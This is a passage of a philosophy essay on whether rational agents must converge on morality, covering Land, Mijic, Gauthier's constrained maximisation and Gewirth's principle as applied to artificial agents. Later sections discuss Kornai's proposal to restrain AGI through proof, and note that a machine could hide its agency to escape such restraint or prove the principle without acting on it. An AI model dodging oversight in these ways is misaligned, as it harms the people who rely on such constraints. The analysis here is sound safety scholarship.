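Mijic and Hollerith recommend adopting the common means as ends. The philosopher Nick Land makes the stronger claim that intelligence has no other ends. In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Pollack quotes Land's central statement of this position: "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land's evidence is that every final value nature has produced began as a means and then outgrew its function. Parents' love for their children, for example, began as a means of spreading the parents' genes.

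Pollack finds this history plausible, but replies that if nature contains no higher purposes, he is free to choose any goal, including the health and happiness of human societies. The history does not support Land's conclusion. A taste for sugar may exist because sugar helped our ancestors survive, but someone who enjoys a cake wants it for its own sake. And if means can become ends, people now have ends, such as friendship and music, that are not among Omohundro's drives.

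*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also argues from evolution. It claims that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is never free of values. It concludes that stories about paperclip makers are highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. This argument gives a reason to expect evolved creatures to care about survival, but a weaker reason to expect the same of designed machines. It also does not show that a paperclip maker is impossible, which a critic of the orthogonality thesis would need to show.

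Land's other main argument concerns what he calls the will to think. He imagines Gandhi being offered a pill that would greatly increase his intelligence but might change his values in ways he cannot foresee. Land thinks Gandhi should take it, because people have no better guide to doing the right thing than intelligence. He adds that anyone who reasons about the choice has already accepted the authority of reasoning.

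An agent can use intelligence to make decisions without valuing it above everything else. A shopkeeper can use a calculator to work out how many calculators to order, and may find that he should order none. One of Land's critics also pointed out that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first try to work out what preserving his values would involve. Land concludes that we really want greater intelligence because we need it to get whatever we want. The same reasoning would imply that the man whose sister had pneumonia really wanted penicillin, when he wanted it only as a means to her recovery.

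The argument has partly persuaded some readers. In *Book review*, on Land's blog posts, jessicata (2024) agrees that people's values change as they think and that the considered values are better, but does not accept that a stable paperclip maker is impossible in theory. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, jessicata develops an alternative view that values are neither independent of intelligence nor completely determined by it, which would still leave room for superintelligent agents with different final goals.

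Some philosophers who reject the orthogonality thesis also oppose Land. *Artificial Will* calls one such group neorationalists. They think that a true intelligence must be able to reshape its own goals indefinitely. Like defenders of orthogonality, they deny that basic drives or ends are essential to intelligence, and they hold that what is the case does not establish what ought to be. Triple Ampersand's polemic *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) accuses Land of making his position immune to reasons. The charge fits the argument about the pill, because if offering a reason against the will to think already concedes the point to Land, no reason could count against him.

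### Driving with no destination

Yudkowsky criticised Mijic's proposal in August 2008. An example from *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates his main complaint. Someone who wants chocolate takes the car keys to drive to a supermarket, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. Taking the keys and driving there no longer serve any purpose. But nearly every agent finds travel useful, so on Mijic's proposal travel is a final value, and the driver should set off anyway.

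Yudkowsky also objected that the proposal counts the same value twice. Suppose good chocolate from the shop next door is worth 10 to someone and worse chocolate from across town is worth 8. That 8 already includes the value of the drive across town as a means to the chocolate. If driving is also worth 3 in itself, the trip is worth 11, and the person drives across town for the worse chocolate instead of buying the better chocolate next door.

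Mijic had proposed things like creativity as values, but not driving. Yudkowsky suspected that Mijic had considered only means that people already find attractive. Mijic had no rule, written down in advance, that admitted creativity and excluded driving. Without one, human taste determines what goes on the list, as it does for Frankena's.

A more sympathetic reader thought Mijic was trying to protect the real part that effort and skill play in enjoying life. If people achieved all their goals instantly and without effort, something would be missing. This is a good reason for people to value some means for their own sake, but it comes from what humans enjoy, so it doesn't apply to the sand counter, which would lose nothing if all the grains were counted at once.

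### Who cares what most agents want?

There is no act that every possible mind would choose. Yudkowsky wrote that whatever a green button does, there could be a mind whose only goal is not to press it. He allowed that someone who assigned weights to all possible minds could probably find buttons that a large majority would press, such as one that supplies free energy. The proposal then has to rely on a majority, which depends on how the minds are weighted.

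Mijic replied that Yudkowsky was assuming a bad definition of objective rightness, which requires every possible computer program to agree with a moral theory. He thought other criteria, "rooted in reality itself", could still single out certain values, which he suggested calling "objectively canonical" instead of right. He was right to reject the definition, but Yudkowsky's most important objection does not depend on it.

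Yudkowsky granted that "How many agents would want this?" has a single correct answer once the weights and the categories of acts are fixed. But so do "How much health is there in this region?", if "health" has a precise meaning, and "Is 91 a prime number?" He imagined creatures called Pebblesorters, who care only about making heaps with a prime number of pebbles. When they learn that 91 is 7 times 13, they have a decisive reason not to want a heap of 91. Mijic would accept the arithmetic and ask why anyone should care, just as a Pebblesorter could accept that most agents want energy and ask him why anyone should care about that.

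Therefore, only someone who already cares about universality has a reason to value something because most agents want it. Yudkowsky traced this concern to a human instinct that a valid argument should persuade anyone. If people may rely on that instinct when they choose their values, he saw no reason they couldn't also rely on their concern for health and happiness.

One reader looked for a version that would bind at least those who accepted it. Under this version, something would count as moral if most agents who accept the definition consider it moral. Such agents could not go on disagreeing, but the definition does not determine what they would agree on. If most of them initially approved of torture, torture would count as moral and they would all approve of it from then on.

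### Shared values with opposed aims

Carl, a commenter on Mijic's blog, raised a different problem. Suppose that one agent wants as much suffering as possible and another wants as much pleasure as possible. Both hold that "agents like me should have power", but the first means agents that promote suffering and the second means agents that promote pleasure. Each would prefer a world with less total power if its opponents lost more than its allies did.

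Mijic answered that his wording had been ambiguous. He meant that the right thing to do would be the same for each agent in a very large set, considered in isolation. This makes the claim consistent but removes much of what people want from a shared morality. The sand counter and the tree planter agree in this way when both want the only digger, and their agreement gives them no way to settle who gets it.

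Agreement among people can mislead in a similar way. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers the argument that people must be close to sharing the same values, because those with very different worldviews all favour health, wealth and autonomy. It finds that this agreement gives good reason to expect only very limited kinds of convergence. For example, two campaigners on opposite sides of a dispute may both want to be rich so that they can defeat each other.

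The shared means might also include something terrible. A reader named Marcello pointed out that destroying all agents with different goals would seem to help with almost any goal, so it might qualify as a universal instrumental value. Another reader replied that animals rarely try to wipe out the rest of their own species, because it would take a great deal of effort and they have more productive things to do. That is a fair point about what agents would choose, but it depends on how hard the rivals are to destroy. An agent strong enough to destroy them easily would still have a reason to do it. Mijic's restriction does not help, since a great many agents, each considered in isolation, could reach the same conclusion about their rivals.

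After long thought, Mijic decided that the criticism was largely correct. He accepted that finding universality compelling is itself a preference, which one can in principle reject. He now called the concept of objective morality nonsense. He thought "objectively canonical" values could probably still be defined, but asked who would care. He still found the exercise useful because it precisely stated an attitude common among transhumanists, which he called techno-worship, and so exposed it to Yudkowsky's criticism too.

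### The argument from competition

A stronger argument for valuing growth does not depend on anyone caring about universality. Land asks whether agents that put the growth of their own intelligence first would beat agents that limit it for the sake of something else. If the first kind always wins, other values will eventually disappear, however attractive people find them now.

A small difference in growth can have this effect. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 5% a year, while the other spends a little on music and grows by 4%. The first group has about 72% of the total after 100 years and more than 99% after 500.

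This does not show that growth has to be a final value. A patient tree planter could also reinvest everything, grow by 5% a year and plant its trees once the competition was over. If the competition never ended, it would have to postpone planting forever. One commenter thought that such an agent would be better off doing nothing and hoping that someone less devoted to means would bring about what it wanted. Another replied that people face a less extreme choice, between giving up a few of the things they value now and risking the loss of many more later, perhaps to aliens. That is a sensible way to frame the decision, but people would have to make it by weighing the things they already value, so it gives them a reason to invest more in growth but not to replace their final goals with it.

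The forecast also assumes that nobody stops the fastest growers. Bacteria can multiply much faster than their host's cells, but the immune system can still defeat them. One of Land's critics suggested that a world government could similarly decide the long-term future, instead of leaving it to selection.

Even if the forecast is correct, it is only about which values will spread. In a related discussion, one participant asked why intelligent species tending towards the same values should count as a moral attractor, and not just a "sad but true attractor" in the psychology of most aliens. Another answered that it would be a fact about morality if morality means the values that creatures have. In that sense, the argument from competition does predict the morality of the future. But someone deciding what to value is not asking which values will be most common in 500 years. The group that spends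 money on music can accept that it will end up with less than 1% of the world's resources and still think the music was worth it. To show that the group is mistaken, Land would also need to assume that whatever prevails is good, and that assumption would equally favour Caligula if he won.

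## The view that rational choice leads to moral constraint

David Gauthier argued that agents who care nothing for one another would achieve more of what they already want if they accepted moral limits on how they pursue it. They would not have to take on new final goals. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) calls such agents egoists, meaning that they maximise whatever they value. What they value need not be their own happiness and has no necessary link with what anyone else values, so the sand counter and the tree planter are both egoists in this sense.

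Gauthier finds a problem with how an egoist chooses when other people are choosing too, but not when the rest of the world stays fixed. In his example, Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away. If Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, Jane can estimate the chance that he'll be needed and decide. But if Brian wants to go only if Jane does, each must choose based on what they expect the other to do.

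### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example of how such choices go wrong. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve less time if neither confesses than if both do.

The machines on the island can face the same problem. Suppose the counter has fuel that the planter needs, and the planter has a lamp that the counter needs. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to send its item across the island (cooperate) or keep it (defect). They will never deal with each other again. The table gives the counter's utility first, on a scale from 0 for a machine's worst outcome to 1 for its best.

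| | Planter cooperates | Planter defects |
|---|---|---|
| Counter cooperates | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| Counter defects | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

If the planter cooperates, the counter gets 1 by defecting and only 2/3 by cooperating. If the planter defects, the counter gets 1/3 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So the counter does better by defecting whatever the planter does, and the same is true for the planter. Both therefore defect and get 1/3 each, when they could have had 2/3 each by cooperating. Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Mutual defection is the only outcome in the table that is not Pareto-optimal.

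The problem also arises in larger groups. Gauthier imagines ten people who can each pay $5 for something worth $1 to each of the ten, such as a little less pollution. If everyone pays, each person gains $5 overall. But if *n* of the others pay, a person gains *n* − 4 dollars by paying too and *n* dollars by not paying. Each person is therefore $4 better off not paying, so nobody pays and nobody gains anything.

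This does not yet show that maximising is a mistake. Gauthier admits that each machine arguably did the best it could and suffered from the other's choice. Hobbes's solution was a ruler who punishes people for breaking agreements, so that it is in their interest to keep them. Policing is expensive, so Gauthier looked for a change that agents could make in themselves. He had once thought this impossible, writing in 1967 that considerations of advantage could never justify accepting a real disadvantage.

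### Straightforward and constrained maximisers

A straightforward maximiser chooses whichever act best serves its goals on each occasion. A constrained maximiser is disposed to cooperate with others it expects to cooperate, even when defecting would serve its goals better. It defects against those it expects to defect, which gives it some protection from exploitation.

Suppose agents can always tell which kind they are dealing with. A straightforward maximiser then gets 1/3 from everyone, because constrained maximisers recognise it and defect. A constrained maximiser also gets 1/3 from straightforward ones, but it gets 2/3 from its own kind. Gauthier concludes that an agent able to choose its own disposition would choose constraint, because constraint better serves whatever it already wants. The argument does not rely on reputation, so it applies even to an agent that will face only one such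 dilemma in its life, provided its partner can tell beforehand how it is disposed to act.

Some game theorists think that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma cannot be rational, because if an agent chose a payoff of 2/3 over a payoff of 1, the payoffs must not have matched its preferences. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, answers that the payoffs can record what each player would choose if the decision were that player's alone. On this reading, they don't determine what a rational player does when the outcome also depends on someone else. Gauthier's claim that cooperation can be rational is therefore coherent, but it still needs an argument.

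### When constraint pays

Real agents cannot read each other perfectly. Uzan-Milofsky (2006) recounts in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* that Parfit raised this problem with an early version of Gauthier's theory. In his main book, *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier assumed instead that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

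Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser that meets a straightforward one fails to recognise it but is itself recognised, and so is exploited. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. In all other cases both parties defect and get 1/3.

A constrained maximiser meets its own kind with probability *r* and then has a chance *p* of getting 2/3 instead of 1/3. It meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − *r* and then has a chance *q* of getting 0 instead of 1/3. Its expected utility is

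1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

A straightforward maximiser gains only by exploiting a constrained one, which gives it 1 instead of 1/3. Its expected utility is

1/3 + 2rq/3

Constraint pays if the first figure is larger, which means that *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* must exceed 2*rq*. Dividing by *rq* gives

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r

This agrees with *Morals by Agreement*, where Gauthier gives a condition for any prisoner's dilemma whose best payoff is 1 and worst is 0. If mutual cooperation is worth *c* and mutual defection *d*, then *p*/*q* must exceed (1 − *d*)/(*c* − *d*) + (1 − *r*)*d*/(*r*(*c* − *d*)). Setting *c* = 2/3 and *d* = 1/3 gives the simpler formula.

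When half the population is constrained, constraint does better only if successful recognition is more than three times as likely as exploitation. Suppose the probability of recognition, *p*, is 0.8 and that of exploitation, *q*, is 0.2, a ratio of 4. A constrained maximiser then has an expected utility of about 0.43, and a straightforward one 0.40. If *q* rises to 0.3, the ratio falls below 3 and the order reverses, with about 0.42 for the constrained maximiser and 0.43 for the straightforward one. The ratio must be higher when constrained agents are rarer, exceeding 11 if one agent in ten is constrained and 101 if one in a hundred is.

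The formula treats *r* as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on their choices. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, constraint has the higher expected utility only once more than a third of the population has adopted it. Members of a population of constrained maximisers would therefore have reason to stay as they are, and so would members of a population of straightforward maximisers. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) makes the related criticism that Gauthier's argument may apply only to a single agent entering a population of simple rule-followers, and not to rational agents who all choose at once.

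Gauthier accepts that whether constraint benefits an agent is an empirical matter. He expects constrained maximisers to improve *p*/*q* by getting better at recognising others and at showing that they are constrained themselves. But straightforward maximisers have just as much reason to get better at disguise. Gauthier grants that pretending to be constrained can sometimes be the best policy and denies only that it must always be. Whether constraint is beneficial may be different for programs that can read each other's code. The philosopher Peter Danielson later simulated agents of this general kind.

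### The terms of cooperation

Most joint projects can divide their gains in many ways, so constrained maximisers also need to know which terms to accept. Gauthier's answer in *Morals by Agreement* is a principle he calls minimax relative concession. Each party begins by claiming the most it could get from cooperating without leaving anyone else worse off than before. Its relative concession is the fraction of its possible gain that it then gives up:

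(claim − outcome) / (claim − starting point)

Rational bargainers, he argued, choose the deal that makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible.

Suppose the counter can count 4 batches a day alone and up to 12 with the planter's help, while the planter can plant 10 rows alone and up to 30 with the counter's help. One possible deal gives them 9 batches and 22 rows. The counter concedes 3/8 of its possible gain, or 37.5%, and the planter concedes 8/20, or 40%. Another deal gives them 10 batches and 18 rows, for concessions of 25% and 60%. Gauthier's principle selects the first deal, because its largest concession is 40% and the second deal's is 60%. The fractions have no units, so nobody has to decide how many rows of trees are worth a batch of sand.

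According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, the principle rests on the idea that bargainers who want a deal, and want the others to keep it, will accept concessions that seem reasonable compared with everyone else's. Uzan-Milofsky objects that this assumes the parties need one another about equally and will not bluff. In practice, one party can often find another partner or wait longer for a deal. Gauthier thought that fully rational people would not risk the gains from cooperation by bluffing or holding out, but a party that can wait may risk very little.

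The result also depends on where the parties start. If the counter had first stolen the planter's tools, the planter would have less to lose from a bad deal. Gauthier therefore adopted a rule he called the Lockean proviso, based on John Locke's theory of property. It forbids agents to better their own position by worsening someone else's, except where they must do so to avoid worsening their own. An agent worsens someone's position by leaving them worse off than they would have been if the agent had been absent.

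In one of Gauthier's examples, two people fish the same river. The one upstream saves money by dumping waste in the water, which harms the catch downstream. The person downstream would be better off if the polluter were not there, so the polluter must pay compensation or find another way to get rid of the waste.

The proviso does not require equality. Gauthier also imagines sixteen Robinson Crusoes on separate islands, one for every combination of clever or stupid, strong or weak, energetic or lazy, and well or badly supplied. The clever, strong and energetic Crusoe with a rich island owes the others nothing, because none of them would be better off without him.

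Gauthier thought rational agents would respect the proviso because victims of force or fraud have no reason to keep a bargain that depends on what was done to them. He expected constrained maximisers to cooperate only on terms that are nearly fair as well as nearly optimal. If they accepted any deal that was slightly better than no deal, others could take advantage of them.

### Whether a rational disposition makes its acts rational

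MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, sets out the main argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards others who have the same disposition. Second, once an agent has acquired this disposition, it is rational to act on it. Someone can accept the first step and reject the second, because if the planter's lamp is already on its way, the counter would still do better to keep its fuel.

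In *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, Darwall (1986) uses the name "Inheritance Principle" for the idea that acts inherit their rationality from a rational disposition. Parfit rejected the principle, pointing out that acquiring a disposition and acting on it are different acts, so a theory can consistently recommend acquiring a disposition to do things it counts as irrational.

In an example from Carlsmith, Eccentric Ed offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will make you disposed, for four hours, to tear out a handful of your hair whenever somebody shouts "Eureka!" Pressing the button is rational. But when your roommate shouts the word that evening, tearing out your hair does not seem rational, because you already have the money.

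Carlsmith notes one difference between this case and Gauthier's. Ed pays for the pressing, whatever happens later, whereas the planter sends its lamp because it predicts that the counter will send the fuel. That makes cooperating look more sensible than tearing out one's hair, but it does not refute Parfit, because his theory assesses each act by what it achieves once the agent has to choose.

Darwall traces the disagreement to two ways of building a theory. Parfit starts with an aim, such as that the agent's life should go as well as possible, and judges acts and dispositions separately by how well they serve it, so there is no reason to expect the best disposition to produce only the best acts. Gauthier starts with what a fully rational person would be like, and holds that there is no separate fact about what it is rational for such a person to do. Darwall finds this close to Kant's approach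 to morality, but in tension with the rest of Gauthier's theory, because the considerations that lead Gauthier to measure rationality by individual utility also favour judging each act by its utility.

Gauthier eventually changed his standard of rational action. According to Hurley's *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's selected essays, Gauthier came to think it implausible that fully rational people would pass up benefits they could gain without making anyone worse off. He later held that rational agents aim together at a Pareto-optimal outcome, so cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is rational without any appeal to dispositions.

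Sugden offers some independent support for a standard of this sort. In his example, two footballers can each go left or right, and they have no time to talk. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, an 11% chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. Both should obviously go right, but a player who asks only "What should I do, given what I expect him to do?" has no decisive reason to, because going right is better only if the other player does the same. The players solve the problem by asking "What should we do?" Sugden calls this team reasoning, and he regards constrained maximisation as a version of it.

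The footballers' case shows that the usual standard is incomplete even for people who want exactly the same thing, but neither footballer gives anything up by thinking as a team. The counter, if it expects the planter to cooperate, gives up a third of a unit by sending the fuel. The later theory does not explain, from the counter's own goals, why an agent that wants only to count sand should adopt a standard that leaves it with less sand.

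The dispute matters less for predicting what agents will do. If the counter has rewritten its own program to send fuel to reliable partners, it will send the fuel whether or not philosophers call the act rational.

### Whether the theory gives the wrong reasons

Carlsmith describes an egoist who beats up a homeless man for fun and gets away with it. If Gauthier is right, the egoist has made a complicated mistake about his own interests, comparable to saving too little for retirement. On this view, the man's suffering matters only because he would not have agreed to terms that permitted the beating. Most people think the suffering itself makes the beating wrong.

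Gauthier replied that a just person does not go on calculating. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon claims that a just man with a ring that made him invisible would behave like anyone else. Uzan-Milofsky quotes Gauthier's answer that such a man was never truly just, because the justice of an act engages a just person's feelings. Hurley describes Gauthier's later comparison with friendship. People benefit from having friends, but someone who acts only for that benefit cannot be a true friend and so does not get it. Similarly, only people who treat a promise as a reason in its own right can get the benefits of a moral life.

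This is a convincing account of how human beings can begin with self-interest and end up with something better, but it relies on human feelings. The sand counter might get every benefit of cooperation from a reliable rule about when to send fuel, without caring about the planter.

Carlsmith once thought the objection about wrong reasons was nearly decisive, but he now finds it less convincing. If all reasons come from what an agent cares about, then any reason for a paperclip maker to spare the homeless man must ultimately relate to paperclips. Gauthier at least looks for such a reason, whereas the usual alternative for people who hold that view is to say that the machine has none.

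### A bargain that nobody made

The agreement in Gauthier's theory is hypothetical, since people never actually met to compare their relative concessions. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to theories of this kind that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement at all, so it cannot bind anyone in the way a promise does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply, that the imagined bargain is a thought experiment for finding out what practical rationality already requires of people who could benefit from agreeing. It is not supposed to bind them as a signed contract would.

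Carlsmith thinks Gauthier's argument has another gap. Suppose you had turned down Ed's offer. Accepting would have been rational, but that gives you no reason to tear out your hair now, when you have neither the disposition nor the money. People would also agree to different terms in different imaginary situations. Rawls's bargainers, for example, do not know who they are, while Gauthier's know their own talents and possessions. Gauthier has to explain why an agent should care about his imaginary bargain more than any other.

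In 2013 Gauthier answered that following the terms people would have agreed to brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That may appeal to people who already value such a society, but the sand counter doesn't value it. A more modest defence is that agents who can recognise each other save time and avoid damage by going straight to terms they would probably have reached anyway. This gives the counter a reason to accept roughly what an actual negotiation would produce, but not to accept Gauthier's principle when its real bargaining power would get it more than the principle allows.

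### Whether threats pay

Without the proviso, agents would benefit under the theory from doing harm before the bargaining starts. A strong agent could beat a weak one every day and then demand concessions in return for stopping. Rawls described the result as "to each according to his threat advantage".

Even legal nuisances can give someone such an advantage. In an example philosophers have discussed since the 1950s, Matthew plays the trumpet and his neighbour Luke plays the piano, and each can hear the other. Matthew minds the noise less, so failing to agree would be less bad for him. Uzan-Milofsky reports that John Nash's bargaining formula gives Matthew 93% of the playing time, while Gauthier's gives him 56%.

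One of Gauthier's two reasons for leaving threats out is that carrying out a threat usually harms the person who made it, so a rational agent would not follow through. Carlsmith answers that constrained maximisers also bind themselves to acts that will not benefit them when the time comes, and asks why they could not do the same with threats. This reply is especially strong against Gauthier because he applies his argument to deterrence in a separate paper, which he cites in his 1983 lecture.

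Gauthier's other reason is that threats waste effort and risk damage on both sides, so rational agents would agree in advance not to use them. Carlsmith finds this more promising, though Gauthier did not work it out in detail. It would also justify a narrower constraint than the proviso. The polluter upstream is threatening nobody and would dump the waste even if there were no bargain to gain from, so a ban on threats would not stop the pollution.

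Defenders can say that victims should refuse to cooperate with anyone who violates the proviso. If everyone downstream did so, polluting might no longer benefit the polluter. But the polluter could equally refuse any deal that requires compensation, and the idea of binding oneself gives no reason to favour the victim's refusal over the polluter's. Who gives way will depend on who would lose less without a deal. Parties too weak to offer anything worth having get no protection from the proviso.

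### Carlsmith's assessment

Carlsmith does not dispute that some form of constrained maximisation can be instrumentally rational, but he thinks Gauthier fails to derive ordinary morality from it, mainly because the theory leaves the weak unprotected and never justifies its choice of bargain. He suspects that Gauthier includes the proviso because he wants to arrive at a familiar liberal morality, and observes that game theorists who don't share that wish do not discuss the proviso.

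Carlsmith also worries that such a wish could distort predictions about advanced AI systems. A paperclip maker that gained from trading with people would have reason to be a reliable trading partner, but only while people had something it needed. Those gains would not give it reason to adopt the rest of liberal morality. He still thinks that being willing to keep the terms one would have wanted can help prevent wars and protect shared resources. He says that if humans met aliens with entirely different values and both sides cooperated when they could have fought, he would want to celebrate with them.

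## The view that being an agent commits one to moral principles

Under Gauthier's theory, an agent owes nothing to those who have nothing it needs. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth looked for a moral principle that would not depend on bargaining power. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts for a purpose, whatever it is, must accept that every agent has rights or else contradict themselves. If he was right, the sand counter contradicts itself when it keeps the digger while people die under a collapsed building.

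### Gewirth's argument

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the argument from the agent's own point of view, in roughly these steps:

1. I act for a purpose, which I regard as good.
2. Freedom and well-being are necessary for achieving any purpose, so they are necessary goods for me.
3. I must therefore have freedom and well-being.
4. So other agents ought not to interfere with my having them, which means that I have a right to them.
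5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes, so every agent has it.

"Good" in the first step means only worth achieving by the agent's own standard, so a burglar regards his burglary as good. Freedom is control over one's behaviour through informed and unforced choice. Well-being has three levels. The basic level covers life, health, food and shelter. The next covers what an agent needs to maintain their abilities, such as not being robbed or deceived, and the highest covers what they need to expand them, such as education and income.

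Gewirth tried to derive what every rational agent must accept, given the judgements it already makes by acting, rather than derive rights directly from facts about what agents need. So, strictly speaking, he concluded that every rational agent must hold that all agents have these rights. He thought this was enough, because what a rational agent ought to do is what it is justified in thinking it ought to do.

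He called the resulting rule the principle of generic consistency. It requires agents to "act in accord with the generic rights" of everyone their actions affect, as well as their own. These are the rights to freedom and well-being. They include a right to help when people cannot secure these goods for themselves and others could help without giving up anything comparable.

### What every agent needs

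Gewirth's second step resembles a claim about convergent instrumental value. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, describes freedom and well-being as a subset of the means that Omohundro and Bostrom list. He adds that Gewirth's claim is stronger, because Gewirth thinks these goods are necessary for all action rather than just useful for most goals.

The stronger claim is harder to defend for arbitrary agents. The shutdown seeker needs enough freedom to reach its switch, but it has no use for education or a long life. The tree planter can achieve its purpose by letting a better machine replace it. In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) themselves doubt that protection against killing would matter much to beings that could be rebooted with little or no loss.

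A defender of Gewirth can shorten the list to whatever an agent needs to act at all, which makes the step nearly true by definition. The argument could still protect people, since its last step would give each agent a right to whatever that agent needs to act, and people need food and shelter even if the counter does not.

### From a need to a right

Most critics think the argument fails between the third and fourth steps. A chess player may need her queen to carry out her plan, and she would be glad if her opponent left it alone, but she does not conclude that he ought to. Similarly, the counter can need the digger without thinking that the planter would do wrong by taking it.

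Gewirth's defence is an argument by contradiction, which a course handout from Pomona College (2021) sets out line by line. Suppose I deny that I have a right to freedom and well-being. Then others may interfere with them, so it is permissible for me not to have them. But I have already accepted that I must have them.

The contradiction depends on using "must" in two senses. In the third step, "I must have freedom" means that I will not achieve my purposes without it. "It is permissible that I not have freedom" concerns what others are entitled to do. The chess player accepts both kinds of statement about her queen without contradicting herself. An agent could also make no judgements about permission. The counter might guard the digger without having any concept of permission.

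Gewirth could reply that the right in the fourth step is only prudential, meaning that the agent claims it based on its own interests. By that standard, the counter must say that others should keep away from its digger. But then the last step shows only that, by the planter's standard, others should keep away from the planter's digger. The counter can accept this as an accurate account of the planter's interests and still take the digger. It would have a reason to hold back only if some standard applied to both machines, and the first four steps don't establish one.

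The last step is stronger if the agent has actually claimed a right on the ground that it is an agent. Suppose a superintelligent machine says that it has rights because of its intelligence, so people have none. It would have to accept that it would lose its rights if it became less intelligent, even though it would still need freedom and well-being to act. That conflicts with its claim to have rights because it is an agent.

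Per Bauhn has tried to strengthen the argument by developing Gewirth's idea of prudence. In *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, he argues that prudence requires agents to identify with the role of an agent in general, and that this gives them reasons both to claim the prudential rights and to recognise the same rights in all agents.

Bauhn's reply works fairly well for human beings. Their purposes change, so they have reason to protect their ability to pursue purposes they do not have yet. But the sand counter has one purpose and expects to keep it, and it values its ability to act only as a means of counting sand. Even a person who thinks of herself as an agent in general may care only about her own freedom.

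### A computer-checked version

In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) translated the argument into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks whether each line of a proof follows from earlier lines and stated premises. Their proof starts with an arbitrarily chosen individual acting on an arbitrary purpose and concludes that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

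In plain words, the main premises are these:

- Whatever purpose an agent acts on is good for that agent, and so is whatever the purpose requires.
- Every purpose requires freedom and well-being, which an agent can have or lack.
- If something is possible, it ought to be the case on condition that it is necessarily good for some agent.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.
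- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is impossible.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that someone has a right to something when it is obligatory that nobody interferes with it. They found that Gewirth's original argument left out the last three premises, at least in the form the proof needs. They also confirmed that the premises are consistent by using a program to search for a case in which all of them hold. It found one with a single individual and two possible situations.

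The checked proof shows that these premises are consistent and that the conclusion follows from them, but not that they are true. The third premise contains the disputed move from a need to a right. In the formal language, "good" is always labeled with the agent concerned but "ought" is not, so what is good for the counter becomes something that simply ought to be the case. The language therefore has no way to express the critics' distinction between what ought to happen by the counter's standard and what ought to happen by the planter's. Extending the conclusion to all agents is then easy, because the proof relies on nothing specific to the individual it started with.

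A critic can accept every step of the proof and still reject the third premise. The fifth premise also needs revision, because taken literally it implies that somebody is interfering with a climber whenever a rockfall makes it impossible for her to act. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say their aim was to show that software can represent and reason with a complex ethical theory, not to defend Gewirth's theory. Their work still helps the debate, because it reduces a 380-page argument to a short list of premises that people can examine one at a time.

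### Kornai's proposal for artificial general intelligence

Kornai had called for such a formal proof in 2014 because he wanted to use Gewirth's principle to restrain artificial general intelligence. He argued that any system that can reason and act on its own purposes would be subject to the principle, whatever its utility function. If the argument was free of error, it would override the orthogonality thesis for every system able to understand it.

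Kornai wanted a mathematical guarantee because he thought no physical safeguard could be reliable enough. He estimated that a very fast machine able to destroy humanity could make at most one fatal error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations if it was to be no more dangerous than natural mass extinctions. The best measurements in physics are accurate to only about 12 digits. Mathematics offers firmer limits. For example, no machine, however intelligent, can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Kornai hoped to bind machines to ethical principles in the same way.

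The comparison is misleading because the theorem about the circle limits what a machine can do whether or not the machine accepts it, whereas Gewirth's argument could show only what a machine must accept to be consistent. An inconsistent machine can still do harm. Kornai sees this difficulty. He calls the pain of contradiction "relatively mild" and notes that people live with it whenever they eat cheesecake they know they should refuse.

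As a remedy, he suggested that more rational systems would restrain less rational ones. To support this, he hoped for a further theorem, that any system of logic able to prove more than the one used for Gewirth's argument would also prove the argument. Machines that respected the principle would then have an evolutionary advantage over machines that did not. He had not proved the theorem and called his remarks speculative. Even with the theorem, a machine that counts sand could prove the principle without acting on it.

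A machine might also accept the principle but not regard people as agents, just as people who think a goldfish has a three-second memory see little reason to respect its freedom. Kornai suggested building the ability to recognise agents deeply into such systems, or proving that every agent ought to have it. *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations* (Kornai, 2025) treats recognition as easy, because agents declare themselves by admitting that they can set their own goals, and by doing so submit to the principle. But a machine that would lose by submitting has a reason not to declare itself.

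After the formal proof appeared, Kornai and colleagues proposed experiments with systems that combine a theorem prover with learned components such as language models. These systems would run in a closed environment where they could only prove theorems. The team describes much of this as a research plan and leaves open whether the part that reasons should control the part that resembles desires, or the other way round, a question they call Hume's problem. The whole proposal depends on the answer, because a theorem prover attached to the sand counter would just help it count unless engineers gave the prover authority over its goals. The restraint would then come from the engineers' design and not from rationality alone.

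### Smith's ideal agent

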